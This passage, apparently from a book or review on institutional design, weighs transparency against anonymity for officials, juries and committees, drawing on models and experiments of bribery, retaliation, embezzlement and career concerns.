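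Voters may also need to know which representatives took the bribe, so the argument so far does not settle whether votes should be secret. Dal Bó extends his model by supposing that voters remove members who support a bad proposal. Suppose each member of a committee of three loses 10 if the proposal passes, and keeping his seat is worth 5 to him. If votes are public, only those who vote yes lose their seats. The outsider can use the decisive-vote trick to avoid compensating anyone for the 10, and pay three members 5 each, or 15 in total. If votes are secret, voters know that a majority was corrupt but not who belonged to it, so they remove all three. Each member then loses 15 if the proposal passes, and the outsider has to compensate two of them, which costs 30. If a seat is worth 30 rather than 5, the outsider pays 80 whether votes are public or secret.

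In this model, public votes never make capture more expensive than secret ones. They help over time by letting voters remove corrupt members and keep honest ones. Dal Bó therefore favours public votes only where voters can punish members strongly and judge the issue well. A voter in a general election represents nobody else, so nothing is lost by keeping the ballot secret. He also thinks secrecy suits central banks such as the European Central Bank, where members might otherwise vote for their home country's interests.

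A secret ballot also has to be believed secret if it is to protect voters. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election and say how likely it was that a party worker could find out how they had voted. When the story included an offer of goods from a rival candidate's worker, 34 per cent thought this not at all likely, compared with about 41 per cent when it did not. People may reason that nobody would buy a vote he could not check. In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, participants who received a bribe trusted the ballot's secrecy less and were more likely to vote for the candidate who had paid them. A politician can therefore weaken the protection of a secret ballot by offering a bribe, even if he cannot see how people vote.

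### Publicity for Vietnamese legislators

People inside a government, as well as outsiders, can punish an official for a visible decision. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested the effects of publicity in Vietnam, a single-party state whose National Assembly lets delegates question ministers. Foreign donors had been funding openness projects in such countries, hoping that journalists and campaigners would hold politicians to account where voters could not. A pilot study in Uganda, which holds competitive elections, offered some encouragement. Legislators there were 50 per cent more likely to take part in later sessions if researchers had published their activity in a scorecard.

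Malesky and colleagues worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 of 463 delegates, chosen at random. Each page had transcripts of debates and questions and a scorecard, updated during one session. On average, the publicity had no detectable effect on how delegates behaved, but it seemed to make them more cautious in places where more people could read the pages. Where about 8 per cent of people had internet subscriptions, as in the two largest cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions than those without, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12 per cent lower.

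At the 2011 election, delegates with pages were 10 per cent less likely to be re-elected. This seems to have been the leadership's doing rather than the voters'. The delegates were less likely to be renominated or were standing in districts that were harder to win, and the leadership controlled both nominations and district assignments. Malesky and colleagues argue that the regime tolerates criticism in the assembly because it is useful to the leaders and stays within limits, but does not want the public to see disagreement at the top. If they are right, a delegate could get into trouble because the public could now read what he had said, even if the leaders learned nothing new from his page.

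The evidence that delegates became quieter is weaker than the design suggests. The researchers assigned the web pages at random, but not internet access, and cities differ from rural provinces in many other ways. *Sunshine works*, a 2013 World Bank comment on the study, questions its use of the internet figures and notes that the two groups of delegates differed before the experiment began. It also calculates that the original results predict a small, statistically insignificant benefit from publicity in the places where more than 80 per cent of delegates work. The re-election result doesn't depend on the internet figures, but the initial differences between the groups could still have affected it.

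### Anonymity in use

The secret ballot is the most familiar way to protect people from threats and bribes. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who also wrote about voting theory, recalled in 1881 that bribery had been rampant when voting was public, and hoped that the secret ballot had largely reduced it. Other institutions go further and hide who the decision-makers are.

American courts sometimes keep jurors' names secret. Zamir and Engel report that judges deciding whether to do so consider whether the defendant is involved in organised crime or belongs to a group able to hurt jurors, whether he has interfered with the courts before, how severe the sentence could be, and whether publicity would expose the jurors to harassment. Some state courts are reluctant, because jurors who learn that their names are secret may infer that the defendant is dangerous. The legal scholar Nancy King has proposed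 making all juries anonymous to prevent that inference. But her proposal would not remove the risk that anonymity makes jurors more punitive. In one experiment with mock juries, anonymous jurors imposed the harshest available punishment significantly more often than jurors whose names were known.

The committee that decides which companies belong in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has between six and ten members, all employees of the firm that runs the index. Until 2019 the public knew only the chairman's name, and since then it has known none of the members' names. A place in the index is valuable; one study found that companies' share prices rose by more than 3 per cent immediately after they joined. The committee follows published criteria but has some discretion, which one estimate puts at about 5 per cent of the index's total value.

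Zamir and Engel suggest that anonymity may explain why the index has succeeded without the legal duties that apply to fund managers. Nobody has tested this, and the index may also have succeeded because the members work for a company that depends on the index's reputation and forbids them to have conflicts of interest. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether a member is profiting from advance knowledge of the decisions.

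During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization kept its expert advisers' names confidential until they had finished their work, to protect them from commercial and political pressure. This kept lobbyists away while the committee was deciding and let people look for conflicts of interest later. But an adviser who knows her name will be released can still worry about revenge or hope for a reward. And while the names were secret, outsiders could not check whether any of the experts had ties to a vaccine maker.

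Studies of students who mark each other's work provide better evidence that anonymity frees people to be critical. According to Zamir and Engel, controlled studies have found that anonymous markers give fewer inflated grades and make more critical comments. A classmate's displeasure is mild retaliation, so it is unclear how far the result extends to officials who fear for their careers or lives.

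### Judges without faces

Colombia and Peru took anonymity to an extreme in the 1990s by hiding the identity of judges in terrorism cases and, in Colombia, drug cases. People called them "faceless judges". Of Colombia's 4,500 judges, 1,600 had received death threats, according to International Commission of Jurists figures that Dal Bó and colleagues cite. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars rather than better pay.

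The objection is that nobody can have a fair trial before a judge he cannot identify. A defendant has the right to an impartial and competent judge, and he can normally ask for a judge to be replaced if, for example, she is related to the victim. He cannot do that if he doesn't know who she is. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Peru in *Castillo Petruzzi*, a case about civilians whom faceless military judges had convicted of treason. One of the court's reasons was that the defendants had no way to assess their judges' competence.

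Defenders of anonymity can answer that a judge who expects a cartel to kill her for convicting is not impartial either. An independent body, rather than the defendant, could check the judge for conflicts of interest, and she could publish her reasons so that a higher court could review them. Zamir and Engel argue that people generally have no absolute right to know who decided their case, and point out that most jurisdictions accept anonymous juries in suitable circumstances, though they do not discuss faceless judges.

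That answer works only if the body checking the judges is independent of the government. The state that appointed an anonymous judge still knows who she is. If it wants a conviction, she is as exposed to pressure from the state as the Vietnamese delegates were, and the defendant and the press can no longer notice it. Anonymity is therefore easiest to defend when the main threat comes from the defendant's side, and hardest in a political trial.

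### When anonymity is justified

Zamir and Engel support anonymity only in some circumstances. They would first ask whether it violates a fundamental right, and then whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They reject it where the decision-maker's own interests are at stake. They think it can help where other people might reward or punish her, depending on several further conditions.

How well anonymity works depends most on whether those who gain from a decision and those who lose have similar power and motivation to influence it. An anonymous official can always reveal herself in secret to someone who would pay for her decision. But if the losers are as able to hurt her as the winners are to reward her, telling anyone is a serious risk. For example, if a member of the S&P committee told a company that he had voted to add it to the index, a company he had helped keep out might learn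 of it.

This protection is weaker in regulation, where a few companies may gain a great deal while millions of people each lose a little. The public is unlikely to find out who made the decision or to retaliate, so an official has less to fear from revealing herself to the industry. Zamir and Engel still think anonymity can help there, because it makes lobbying harder to organise and most officials keep confidences. The law can reinforce this, as in California, where a court employee who knowingly discloses sealed information about jurors commits a crime.

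They also see a stronger case for anonymity when the right decision is likely to be unpopular, and when the people who do the job tend to be cautious, because a cautious official may give in to pressure that nobody has yet applied. Anonymity can also persuade people to serve who would otherwise be afraid to, which is the problem Dal Bó and colleagues identified. But it may put off people who want public recognition for their work.

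The main drawback of anonymity is that it can make officials careless. In one experiment, mock jurors who expected to justify their decision remembered the evidence better and were less influenced by the order in which they heard it. Zamir and Engel would reduce this problem by having anonymous officials explain their decisions and answer to somebody inside the institution. They are less sure about adding a secret vote, which gives committee members more protection from outsiders but also means that they no longer have to answer to each other.

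Anonymity is also harder to preserve when only a handful of experts could have written a review, because the text may make its author obvious. Name-Correa and Yildirim show that a small pool makes bribery easier. If an outsider knows that one of ten experts will judge his project but not which one, he has to bribe all ten or accept a high chance of missing the right one. The nine who are not involved have no reason to tell him so once he has promised to pay. With only two or three candidates, he can afford to bribe them all. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore recommend that an institution with a small pool announce how many people will decide but not who they are, so that the outsider knows he would have to win over several people but not which ones.

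The dues collector meets few of these conditions. A member who wants to avoid paying has a strong motive to threaten her, while the other members each lose only a little if she gives in. But she also handles the money, so hiding her name would make it easier for her to steal. Whether the protection from threats would outweigh that risk depends on how often people carry out such threats and how far officials give in to them. When Zamir and Engel made their proposal in 2021, they gave no figures for either and called for more empirical and theoretical research.

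## An experiment that measured both effects

Three years after calling for more evidence, Engel and Zamir published an experiment that, as far as they knew, was the first to measure the two effects against each other. They recruited 558 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and paired them at random, one as a citizen and the other as a tax official. The citizen could respond to what the official did in 137 pairs (the transparency condition) but not in the other 142 (the anonymity condition). Nobody learned anyone's real name in either condition, so anonymity meant only that the citizen could neither report the official nor hurt her.

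### The game

The citizen starts with 15 units of experimental money and owes a tax of 5. The official starts with 10. The citizen moves first. He either declares his income and pays the tax, or hides his income and keeps all 15.

If he pays, the official can pass the tax on and keep her 10, or embezzle it and have 15. Under transparency, the citizen can then report her. This costs him 2 and costs her a fine of 10. If he evades the tax, the official can ignore it, or spend 2 of her own units to have him penalised, which costs him 10. Under transparency, he can then spend another 2 to retaliate, and she loses 5. The game can end in six ways:

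| What happens | Citizen ends with | Official ends with | Possible under anonymity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays, she passes the tax on | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| He pays, she embezzles, he does nothing | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| He pays, she embezzles, he reports her | 8 | 5 | No |
| He evades, she does nothing | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| He evades, she penalises him, he accepts it | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| He evades, she penalises him, he retaliates | 3 | 3 | No |

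A citizen who reports an official does not get his tax back. He spends 2 units to punish the official for taking public money, which in the laboratory came from the experimenters' budget.

Engel and Zamir told participants that the game was about tax evasion and corruption, because people find a game of this length hard to follow in the abstract. They also explained each ending on a separate slide and tested whether participants had understood. Participants then decided what they would do in each situation before knowing which one they would face. Every official, for example, chose both whether to embezzle if her citizen paid and whether to penalise him if he didn't. Afterwards, participants guessed how people in the other role had behaved and earned more for accurate guesses.

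### What the model predicts

Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting with the last move and working backwards. Suppose both players care only about money and know this about each other. Reporting and retaliating each cost the citizen 2 and gain him nothing, so he never does either. The official would therefore embezzle any tax she received. Penalising an evader costs her 2 and gains her nothing, so she never does that. The citizen can foresee both, so he evades. Every pair ends with 15 for the citizen and 10 for the official, and transparency makes no difference because nobody would use the powers it gives them.

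Real people often punish someone who has wronged them or broken a rule, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Engel and Zamir therefore built a second version of the model, in which the citizen may be honest or selfish, willing or unwilling to report theft, and vengeful or not. The official may be honest or selfish, and willing or unwilling to penalise evaders. They work through twelve combinations of these traits, assuming at first that each player knows the other's traits.

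Anonymity changes nothing in seven of the twelve cases. In two, it replaces tax evasion with embezzlement, so the public loses the money either way. It does harm in another two, where a selfish official would have stayed honest because the citizen was ready to report her. It helps in only one, where the citizen wants to evade tax and would take revenge if penalised, and the official is honest and would penalise him unless she expected to suffer for it. The dues collector who gives in to a threatening member is in this position.

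How often each combination occurs is a question about people, and the model cannot answer it. It does show what to look for. Transparency should do better than anonymity under four conditions:

- many citizens are honest, or many officials penalise evasion, so that there is tax to protect
- many officials are dishonest
- many citizens report embezzlement
- few citizens retaliate

Anonymity should work better when many officials enforce the tax and few are dishonest. Engel and Zamir publicly registered these two outcomes as rival predictions before running the experiment.

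### What the participants did

The table compares how many participants made each choice with how many the people in the other role expected to make it.

| Percentage who | Anonymity: actual | Anonymity: expected | Transparency: actual | Transparency: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzled (officials) | 66 | 62 | 33 | 52 |
| Penalised evasion (officials) | 36 | 48 | 34 | 53 |
| Evaded tax (citizens) | 23 | 37 | 26 | 36 |
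| Reported embezzlement (citizens) | – | – | 40 | 45 |
| Retaliated (citizens) | – | – | 17 | 31 |

Transparency halved embezzlement, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The small changes in evasion and enforcement were well within the margin of error.

The share of tax that citizens paid and officials passed on to the public budget rose from 26.1 per cent under anonymity to 48.9 per cent under transparency. Engel and Zamir note that 48.9 per cent is close to a field trial's estimate that people comply 44 per cent of the time when nobody else reports their income to the tax authority. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the field figure covers only whether taxpayers pay, and about 74 per cent of citizens in the experiment paid under transparency. The rest of the experiment's shortfall came from theft by officials.

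The citizen, the official and the public together received 25.6 units under anonymity and 25.3 under transparency. No outcome of the game yields more than 25 units, so these totals must include other earnings, probably the bonuses for accurate guesses. Embezzlement moves 5 units from the public to the official without changing the total, so the total cannot show the benefit of preventing it. The similar totals therefore don't count against transparency. Punishment does lower the total, because it uses up money. In cash, officials earned £8.72 on average under anonymity and £8.15 under transparency, while citizens earned £7.92 and £7.71.

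The results also help explain why some officials spent their own money to penalise evaders. Enforcement fell by only two percentage points when stealing became riskier, which Engel and Zamir take as a sign that most of these officials wanted to uphold the rule. A corrupt official also has a selfish reason to penalise evaders, because they leave her nothing to steal, but if that had been the usual motive, enforcement should have fallen further.

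### Why officials stole less

The obvious explanation is that officials were afraid of being reported. Let *p* be the probability that the citizen reports a theft. An official who embezzles ends with 15 if he keeps quiet and 5 if he doesn't, so on average she gets 15 − 10*p*. Honesty gives her 10 for certain. Stealing stops paying when

15 − 10p < 10, or p > 1/2

Engel and Zamir write the threshold as *t*/*s*, the tax divided by the fine. Exceeding it is the same condition as *pL* > *G* in the earlier account of deterrence, with a gain of 5 and a penalty of 10.

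Only 40 per cent of citizens chose to report, which was below that threshold, so embezzling still paid 11 units on average. Officials expected 45 per cent to report, which would have lowered the average to 10.5 units. An official who cared only about her average earnings should therefore have stolen in both conditions, yet about half of those who would have stolen under anonymity did not steal under transparency.

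Conscience could explain why transparency deterred officials who still expected a small gain from stealing. Engel and Zamir's model includes a mental cost of breaking a rule, measured in the same units as money, and an official stays honest if this cost exceeds her expected gain. Stealing gains her 5 units under anonymity but, if she expects a 45 per cent chance of a report, only half a unit on average under transparency. An official whose mental cost lies between those amounts will therefore steal under anonymity but not under transparency. A mild dislike of risk has a similar effect, since stealing under transparency means giving up a certain 10 units for a gamble that yields either 5 or 15. Officials who thought embezzlement more blameworthy were less likely to embezzle, which fits the explanation based on conscience.

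One result doesn't fit this account well. If the chance of a report influenced officials, those who expected more reports should have stolen less, but Engel and Zamir found no such pattern. The guesses about reporting may have been a poor measure of what officials were thinking, because participants made them after choosing and guessed about citizens in general, while each official had to worry about only one. Still, the missing pattern leaves room for other explanations.

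Officials may have disliked knowing that someone could see what they did and object to it. In the experiment by Corrado and colleagues, people offered fewer bribes when their group would find out, even though exposure carried no penalty and did not reveal their names. Engel and Zamir also cite García-Gallego and colleagues (2020), who found that the presence of independent observers reduced corruption. However, Kogler, Olsen and Bogaers (2020), in *Enhanced anonymity in tax experiments does not affect compliance*, found that giving participants more anonymity did not change how much tax they paid. That is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who keep their own money may feel less exposed than people who steal from the public.

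The instructions may also have affected behavior. Under transparency, participants saw a diagram in which embezzlement could lead to a fine. Under anonymity, the diagram showed a penalty for tax evasion but none for embezzlement, so some officials may have concluded that the game permitted them to steal. Such officials might have judged embezzlement less harshly afterwards, but participants in both conditions rated its blameworthiness at about 1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2.

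Half of the officials under transparency were women, compared with 39 per cent under anonymity, but this difference cannot explain much of the fall in embezzlement. Even if every man had embezzled and no woman had, it would account for only 11 of the 33 percentage points.

If officials were mainly reacting to the possibility of being reported, an institution needs someone who can receive a report and act on it, but publicity might be enough if they disliked being seen. Engel and Zamir introduced visibility, reporting and retaliation together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. A third condition, in which citizens could report an official but not retaliate, would have helped separate these effects.

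### How much damage retaliation did

The retaliation rate of 17 per cent comes from very few people. Engel and Zamir describe it as a share of all citizens, but only those who evade tax can be penalised for it, and about 36 citizens evaded tax under transparency. Six of those 36 would make 17 per cent. The stated margin of error, from just above 3 per cent to just under 30, is about what a group of 36 would produce and is much too wide for a group of 137.

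Officials expected 31 per cent of citizens to retaliate, while the measured rate was 17 per cent. Engel and Zamir say the officials greatly overestimated the danger, but their statistical test treats the 17 per cent as exact. The true rate could be almost 30 per cent, so the officials may have been nearly right.

Successful threats leave no retaliation to count, so a better measure is whether officials let more evaders go when citizens could retaliate. Enforcement was 34 per cent when they could and 36 per cent when they could not. Given the size of the experiment, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 10. Fear of retaliation could therefore have stopped a fair number of officials from enforcing the tax without the experiment detecting it.

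The model helps to explain why the effect might be small. An official who penalises an evader must get some satisfaction from it, because it costs her money. Let *x* be the value of that satisfaction in units. Under anonymity she acts if *x* is greater than 2. Under transparency she also risks losing 5, so she acts only if

x > 2 + 5r

where *r* is the probability of retaliation. At the 31 per cent that officials expected, the threshold rises to 3.55. Retaliation therefore deters only officials whose satisfaction lies between 2 and 3.55. Those who care less would not have acted in any case, and those who care more will act regardless.

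Transparency would still have collected more tax even if threats had made evasion far more common. With embezzlement at 33 per cent, the budget receives 67 per cent of whatever citizens pay. If *e* is the share who evade, anonymity collects more only if

(1 − e) × 0.67 < 0.261

which requires *e* to be greater than about 0.61. Evasion would have had to rise from 26 to 61 per cent before anonymity became the better choice. The margin of error on the difference in evasion between the two conditions allows for an increase of about 14 percentage points over anonymity, to less than 40 per cent. For these participants and these payoffs, the result is secure.

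It is less secure if officials are more honest. Suppose that transparency always halves embezzlement and that evasion stays at its measured rates, 22.5 per cent under anonymity and 26.2 per cent under transparency. If a share *z* of officials steal when nobody can report them, anonymity collects more tax when

0.775 × (1 − z) > 0.738 × (1 − z/2)

This holds when *z* is below about 9 per cent. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on a difference in evasion that may be due to chance. If the true difference is zero, anonymity never collects more. Still, the calculation shows that the case for transparency depends heavily on the rate of embezzlement, which was 66 per cent among participants who had the chance. If few officials steal, there is little theft for transparency to prevent, and even a slight increase in evasion can cancel the benefit.

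### Outside the laboratory

Engel and Zamir cautiously conclude that Brandeis was right to favor transparency, unless policymakers have reason to think their officials are law-abiding or their citizens are likely to make threats. They acknowledge that the answer depends on local circumstances.

The officials in the experiment were ordinary people given the role at random. Engel and Zamir cite research suggesting that public service attracts people who want to help others, and add that it may also attract unusually conscientious or cautious people. A real official may also lose a career over a suspicion of corruption, especially where corruption is rare. The diagram showed what the citizen and the official stood to gain or lose, but not the harm to the public. Leaving out the harm may have made stealing seem more acceptable. In the experiment by García-Gallego and colleagues, people behaved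 less corruptly when someone present lost money because of the corruption. Engel and Zamir suggest adding such victims to a future version of their game.

The harm an official could suffer was also mild. Retaliation cost her 5 units, the same amount she could gain by stealing. If the probability of retaliation stayed at 17 per cent but the harm rose to 50 units, her expected loss would be 8.5 units, more than four times the cost of penalising an evader. Colombian drug traffickers threatened judges with death, a much worse harm, so we can learn little about such cases from the experiment.

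Engel and Zamir acknowledge that retaliating costs the citizen only 2 units, but point out that this is a large part of the 5 he has left after his fine. They suggest that this cost may reflect how governments in some countries treat people who threaten officials, and argue that the more severely a government reacts, the less anyone needs to worry about this drawback of transparency. Their argument depends on the government finding out who made the threat.

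Citizens in the game can report only officials who have stolen. The experiment therefore also leaves out false accusations, which the dues collector fears and which would weaken the deterrent.

Reports in the game are also unrealistically effective. The citizen always knows when the official has embezzled his tax, and every report leads to a fine. Few real taxpayers can trace their money after paying it. If only half of the reports had succeeded, a 40 per cent reporting rate would have meant a 20 per cent risk of punishment, and embezzling would have paid 13 units on average. Engel and Zamir reply that embezzlement is a crime in nearly every country, so an official whom a citizen reports by name is likely to face punishment. But they accept that where many officials are corrupt and protect one another, citizens have more to fear from reporting them.

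#### Threats and bribes in advance

Citizens could not warn officials that they would retaliate, so an official had to imagine the danger herself and may not have given it much thought. Engel and Zamir correctly point out that a citizen gains nothing by actually hurting an official before she decides, but extortion usually begins with a warning. A warning can make an official take seriously a risk she would otherwise have overlooked. It may also commit the citizen to retaliating, because he looks weak if he then does nothing.

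Participants also chose in advance how they would respond to being penalised, and people who calmly consider a hypothetical fine may be less vengeful than people who have just received one. People took costly revenge much more often in the earlier bribery experiment by Engel and other colleagues, perhaps because a broken bargain provokes more anger than a penalty for breaking the law.

The game did not include bribery, although Zamir and Engel had earlier defended anonymity as a protection against both bribes and threats. Including bribes could have made anonymity look better, but citizens who can report an official might also have exposed some of the bribes.

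#### More than one round

Each pair played once. Real taxpayers may face the same official again, which makes retaliation more worthwhile. But an official can also build a reputation by penalising evaders from the start, and a citizen caught once may expect closer attention. Engel and Zamir therefore think repetition could favour either side. They chose a single round because learning and reputation would have made it harder to tell what caused the results.

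Participants would probably have changed their behaviour after learning how others behaved. Officials expected more retaliation than there was, so experience might have made them more willing to enforce the tax. They also slightly overestimated how many citizens would report them, and learning the true rate might have led more of them to steal, much as the advisers in Kartal and Tremewan's experiment grew bolder over the rounds. Citizens made the largest mistake by thinking that about half of officials would penalise evasion, when only about a third would. The threshold for citizens is one half, as it is for officials, so at the actual rate evasion paid about 11.5 units on average before any retaliation, compared with 10 for paying the tax. Citizens who discovered this might have evaded more in both conditions.

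Over several rounds, the two players could also collude, with him overlooking her thefts in return for her overlooking his evasion. Engel and Zamir suggest that each might use the power to intervene as a bargaining chip. Another experiment suggests that making people identifiable may not prevent such deals. In *Is transparency an anti-corruption myth?*, Murray, Frijters and Schaffner gave players a reason to pair up and favour each other at everyone else's expense. Identifying the players with photographs produced no overall improvement.

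#### Other people who might be watching

Only the citizen in the game can stop a corrupt official, so an anonymous official can steal without risk. Few institutions leave their officials so unchecked. A supervisor who caught 40 per cent of thefts and imposed the same fine would have exposed an anonymous official to the same risk as the citizens did under transparency. With such a supervisor in place, much of transparency's advantage might disappear.

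But supervisors would have to be unusually good to catch that many. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, the ordinary chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. Auditors also lack the first-hand knowledge that citizens have when their own cases go wrong. Engel and Zamir add that officials who expect harsh treatment from their supervisors have more reason to hide what they have done.

Having more people watch could make transparency either more or less effective. Engel and Zamir argue that an experiment with pairs may understate the benefit, because once an official's name is public, journalists and campaign groups can look into her conduct too. They also consider that each citizen might leave the reporting to somebody else. *Civic Engagement as Constraint on Corruption* (2024) examined a similar problem in an experiment where citizens had little incentive to help curb corruption. Their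 involvement was a powerful check on it when they could encourage one another by showing approval. This suggests that citizens can do better in a group than alone, at least if they know what the others are doing.

#### Other countries

Most participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the group was well educated overall. Engel and Zamir suggest that their results are likely to be a lower bound for countries where corruption and tax evasion are more common. That would hold if those countries differed only in having more officials who steal. But retaliation there may also be more frequent and more violent, and reports less likely to succeed. These differences would favour anonymity or weaken the benefit of transparency, so the effect could be smaller than in the experiment.

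Engel and Zamir's article appeared in the *International Review of Law and Economics* in June 2024. No replication or later study that builds on its design seems to have been published. Nobody appears to have run the game with severe retaliation, bribes or real officials, so the points at which anonymity would become the better choice have been calculated but not tested.

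## Which part of a decision is made visible

Being watched can change what officials do even when nobody is threatening or paying them. Most officials want to keep their jobs or get better ones, so they care whether others think they are competent or loyal, a motive economists call "career concerns". It can make an official work harder, but it can also lead her to choose whatever people expect a capable official to choose, even when she has reason to think it is wrong.

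This temptation, like the effects described so far, depends on what people can see, which is one reason the two sides often talk past each other. The best field evidence for disclosure comes from audits, which show what happened to public money. The warnings about bribes and threats mostly concern names and individual votes. Someone could accept both the evidence and the warnings, and support publishing a committee's accounts but not its members' votes.

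### An expert who wants to look able

Prat separates actions from consequences in a model where no outsider misuses the information. An expert chooses an action for a principal, and her only reason to prefer one action to another is that she wants to look able. The principal cannot tie her pay to her performance, but he can replace her if he comes to doubt her ability.

Prat gives a numerical example that can be applied to a health official who decides each year whether to change the flu vaccine. In half of all years the virus has changed and the vaccine should change too. Half of officials are able. An able official always notices when the virus has changed, but when it hasn't, her judgement is no better than a coin toss. Other officials' judgement is always no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the official herself, knows which kind she is.

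An able official who follows her own judgement is right three quarters of the time, and a less able one is right half the time. The two types are equally likely, so the average is 5/8. Suppose the public learns only whether she was right. Success raises the probability that she is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. She therefore wants to be right, and she follows her own judgement because it is the best guide she has.

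Now suppose the public also sees whether she changed the vaccine. If people assume that officials follow their own judgement, they will put the probability that she is able at:

| | The virus had changed | The virus had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| She changed the vaccine | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She kept the old one | 0 | 1/2 |

An official who keeps the old vaccine when the virus has changed shows that she is not able, because an able official would have noticed. Changing the vaccine never makes her look worse than keeping it and sometimes makes her look better, so she will be tempted to change it even when she thinks the virus is probably unchanged. If she believes there is a one in three chance that the virus has changed, she expects the public, on average, to put the probability that she is able at 5/9 if she changes the vaccine and 1/3 if she keeps it.

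The only stable outcome is for all officials to make the same choice, whatever they believe. They are then right only half the time, and the public learns nothing about which officials are competent. Prat concludes that disclosing officials' actions can make their decisions worse and make the officials harder to judge.

This is compatible with Holmstrom's theorem that extra information about an agent's effort cannot hurt the principal, because the theorem assumes that the principal can set in advance how the agent's pay will depend on that information. In Prat's model, the principal can only draw conclusions about the official afterwards, and she acts to influence those conclusions. The harm also arises only when one judgement reflects much better on the official than the other. If spotting an unchanged virus were as impressive as spotting a changed one, she would have no reason to pretend.

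Prat finds that the more a principal gains by promising not to look at the action, the more he is tempted to look once the official has acted, so a promise of secrecy may need a rule to enforce it. He also finds that showing actions is safer when people can see results too, because an official who only pretends to have spotted a change is more likely to turn out wrong. Visible results didn't prevent the pretence in the vaccine example, but they make it riskier.

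### When visible results do harm

*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that letting the principal see the results of an expert's decisions can make the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Theorists once thought that seeing results could only improve the expert's decisions.

For example, an engineer thinks a dam is 80 per cent likely to hold. A needless evacuation would do 100 units of harm, and failing to evacuate before a collapse would do 1,000. The expected harm is 80 if she evacuates people and 200 if she doesn't, so she should evacuate them, even though the evacuation will probably prove needless. If the public later learns whether the dam held and judges her only on whether her decision matched that result, she protects her reputation by telling people to stay. Publishing the result therefore does harm if she would otherwise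 have ordered the evacuation. Safety tests of AI models involve a similar imbalance, because clearing a dangerous model does much more harm than holding back a safe one.

Visible results can also affect what other people tell the official. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li, 2024) models a politician who gets her information from a lobbyist. Suppose the lobbyist wants the government to build a tunnel, which has a 30 per cent chance of being the right choice. He designs a study and has to give her its recommendation, whatever it is. An able politician already knows the right choice, but a less able one relies on the study.

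If she doesn't care about her reputation, she will build the tunnel whenever the study makes it at least as likely to be the right choice as the wrong one. The lobbyist can exploit this with a study that recommends the tunnel whenever it is the right choice and often when it is the wrong one. The study can recommend the tunnel 60 per cent of the time and be wrong in half of those cases.

A politician who wants to look able is harder to persuade if the public knows what the lobbyist wants, because able politicians sometimes reject his advice and rejecting it makes her look able too. If she now needs to be 60 per cent sure, the study can recommend the tunnel only half the time, and its wrong recommendations fall from 30 to 20 per cent of all cases.

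Publishing the decision's outcome weakens this pressure on the lobbyist. If the decision-maker rejects a tunnel that would have been a good idea, everyone will know that she lacks ability. She therefore gains less by defying the lobbyist, and he can persuade her with a less informative study. Li concludes that the public may do better not to learn how the decision turned out, as long as it knows what the lobbyist wanted. He supports lobbying registers like the one the European Parliament adopted in 2019, which requires lobbyists to declare their policy preferences. The United States requires them to disclose only who they are and whom they lobby.

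Li's argument holds only if the lobbyist cannot hide a study that goes against him. If he can, he may mislead the decision-maker no matter how independent she wants to look, and publishing results would then be one of the few checks on him.

### Committees under observation

Members of a committee can pool what they know, but only if they are willing to admit what they don't know. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested this on 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two committee members decided whether a hidden jar was blue or red while a third student observed them. Each member had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant getting a ball that was certain to match the jar's colour. Otherwise, the ball matched only 55 per cent of the time. The members told each other a colour in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The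 committee chose blue unless both voted red.

The observer estimated how likely members were to be well informed. Members earned more when the estimate was higher, and nothing for choosing correctly. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer could see before making the estimate.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
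| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and the votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer saw only the decision, she could not tell the members apart, so they did best by sharing what they knew to reach the right answer. When she saw everything, a poorly informed member had reason to hide how little he knew. He also had reason not to change his mind after the straw poll, because a well-informed member never would. Two members who had announced different colours therefore tended to stick to them, and the committee chose blue by default.

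The damage was clearest when the jar was red and a well-informed member had a colleague with a blue ball. To get the right answer, the colleague only had to defer to him. These pairs never made a mistake when the observer saw only the decision, but they were wrong 23 per cent of the time when she saw the votes and 45 per cent when she also saw the discussion. Theory predicts that all the pairs in the last group would have been wrong if members had cared only about their earnings, so many students were more honest than was in their financial interest.

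The overall increase in errors, from 27 to 33 per cent, is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. There is much stronger evidence that full transparency made committees worse at recognising a red jar and better at recognising a blue one. That trade-off could suit a drug regulator who fears approving a dangerous medicine more than rejecting a useful one. The observers in the experiment earned three times as much from a correct decision when the jar was blue as when it was red. They earned slightly more under full transparency than under secrecy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

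When the votes were published but not the discussion, error rates were close to those under full transparency. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that members would talk honestly in private and decide as well as a secret committee. They suggest that some well-informed members misled their colleagues in the straw poll. A member looks better when his colleague votes for the wrong colour, so he gains by keeping what he knows to himself.

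#### Members with interests of their own

Real committee members usually care about the decision as well as their reputations. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) models members who want to reach the correct decision and look competent, but who also lean towards one option for private reasons. Competent members know which option is correct, the others have no information about it, and any member can abstain.

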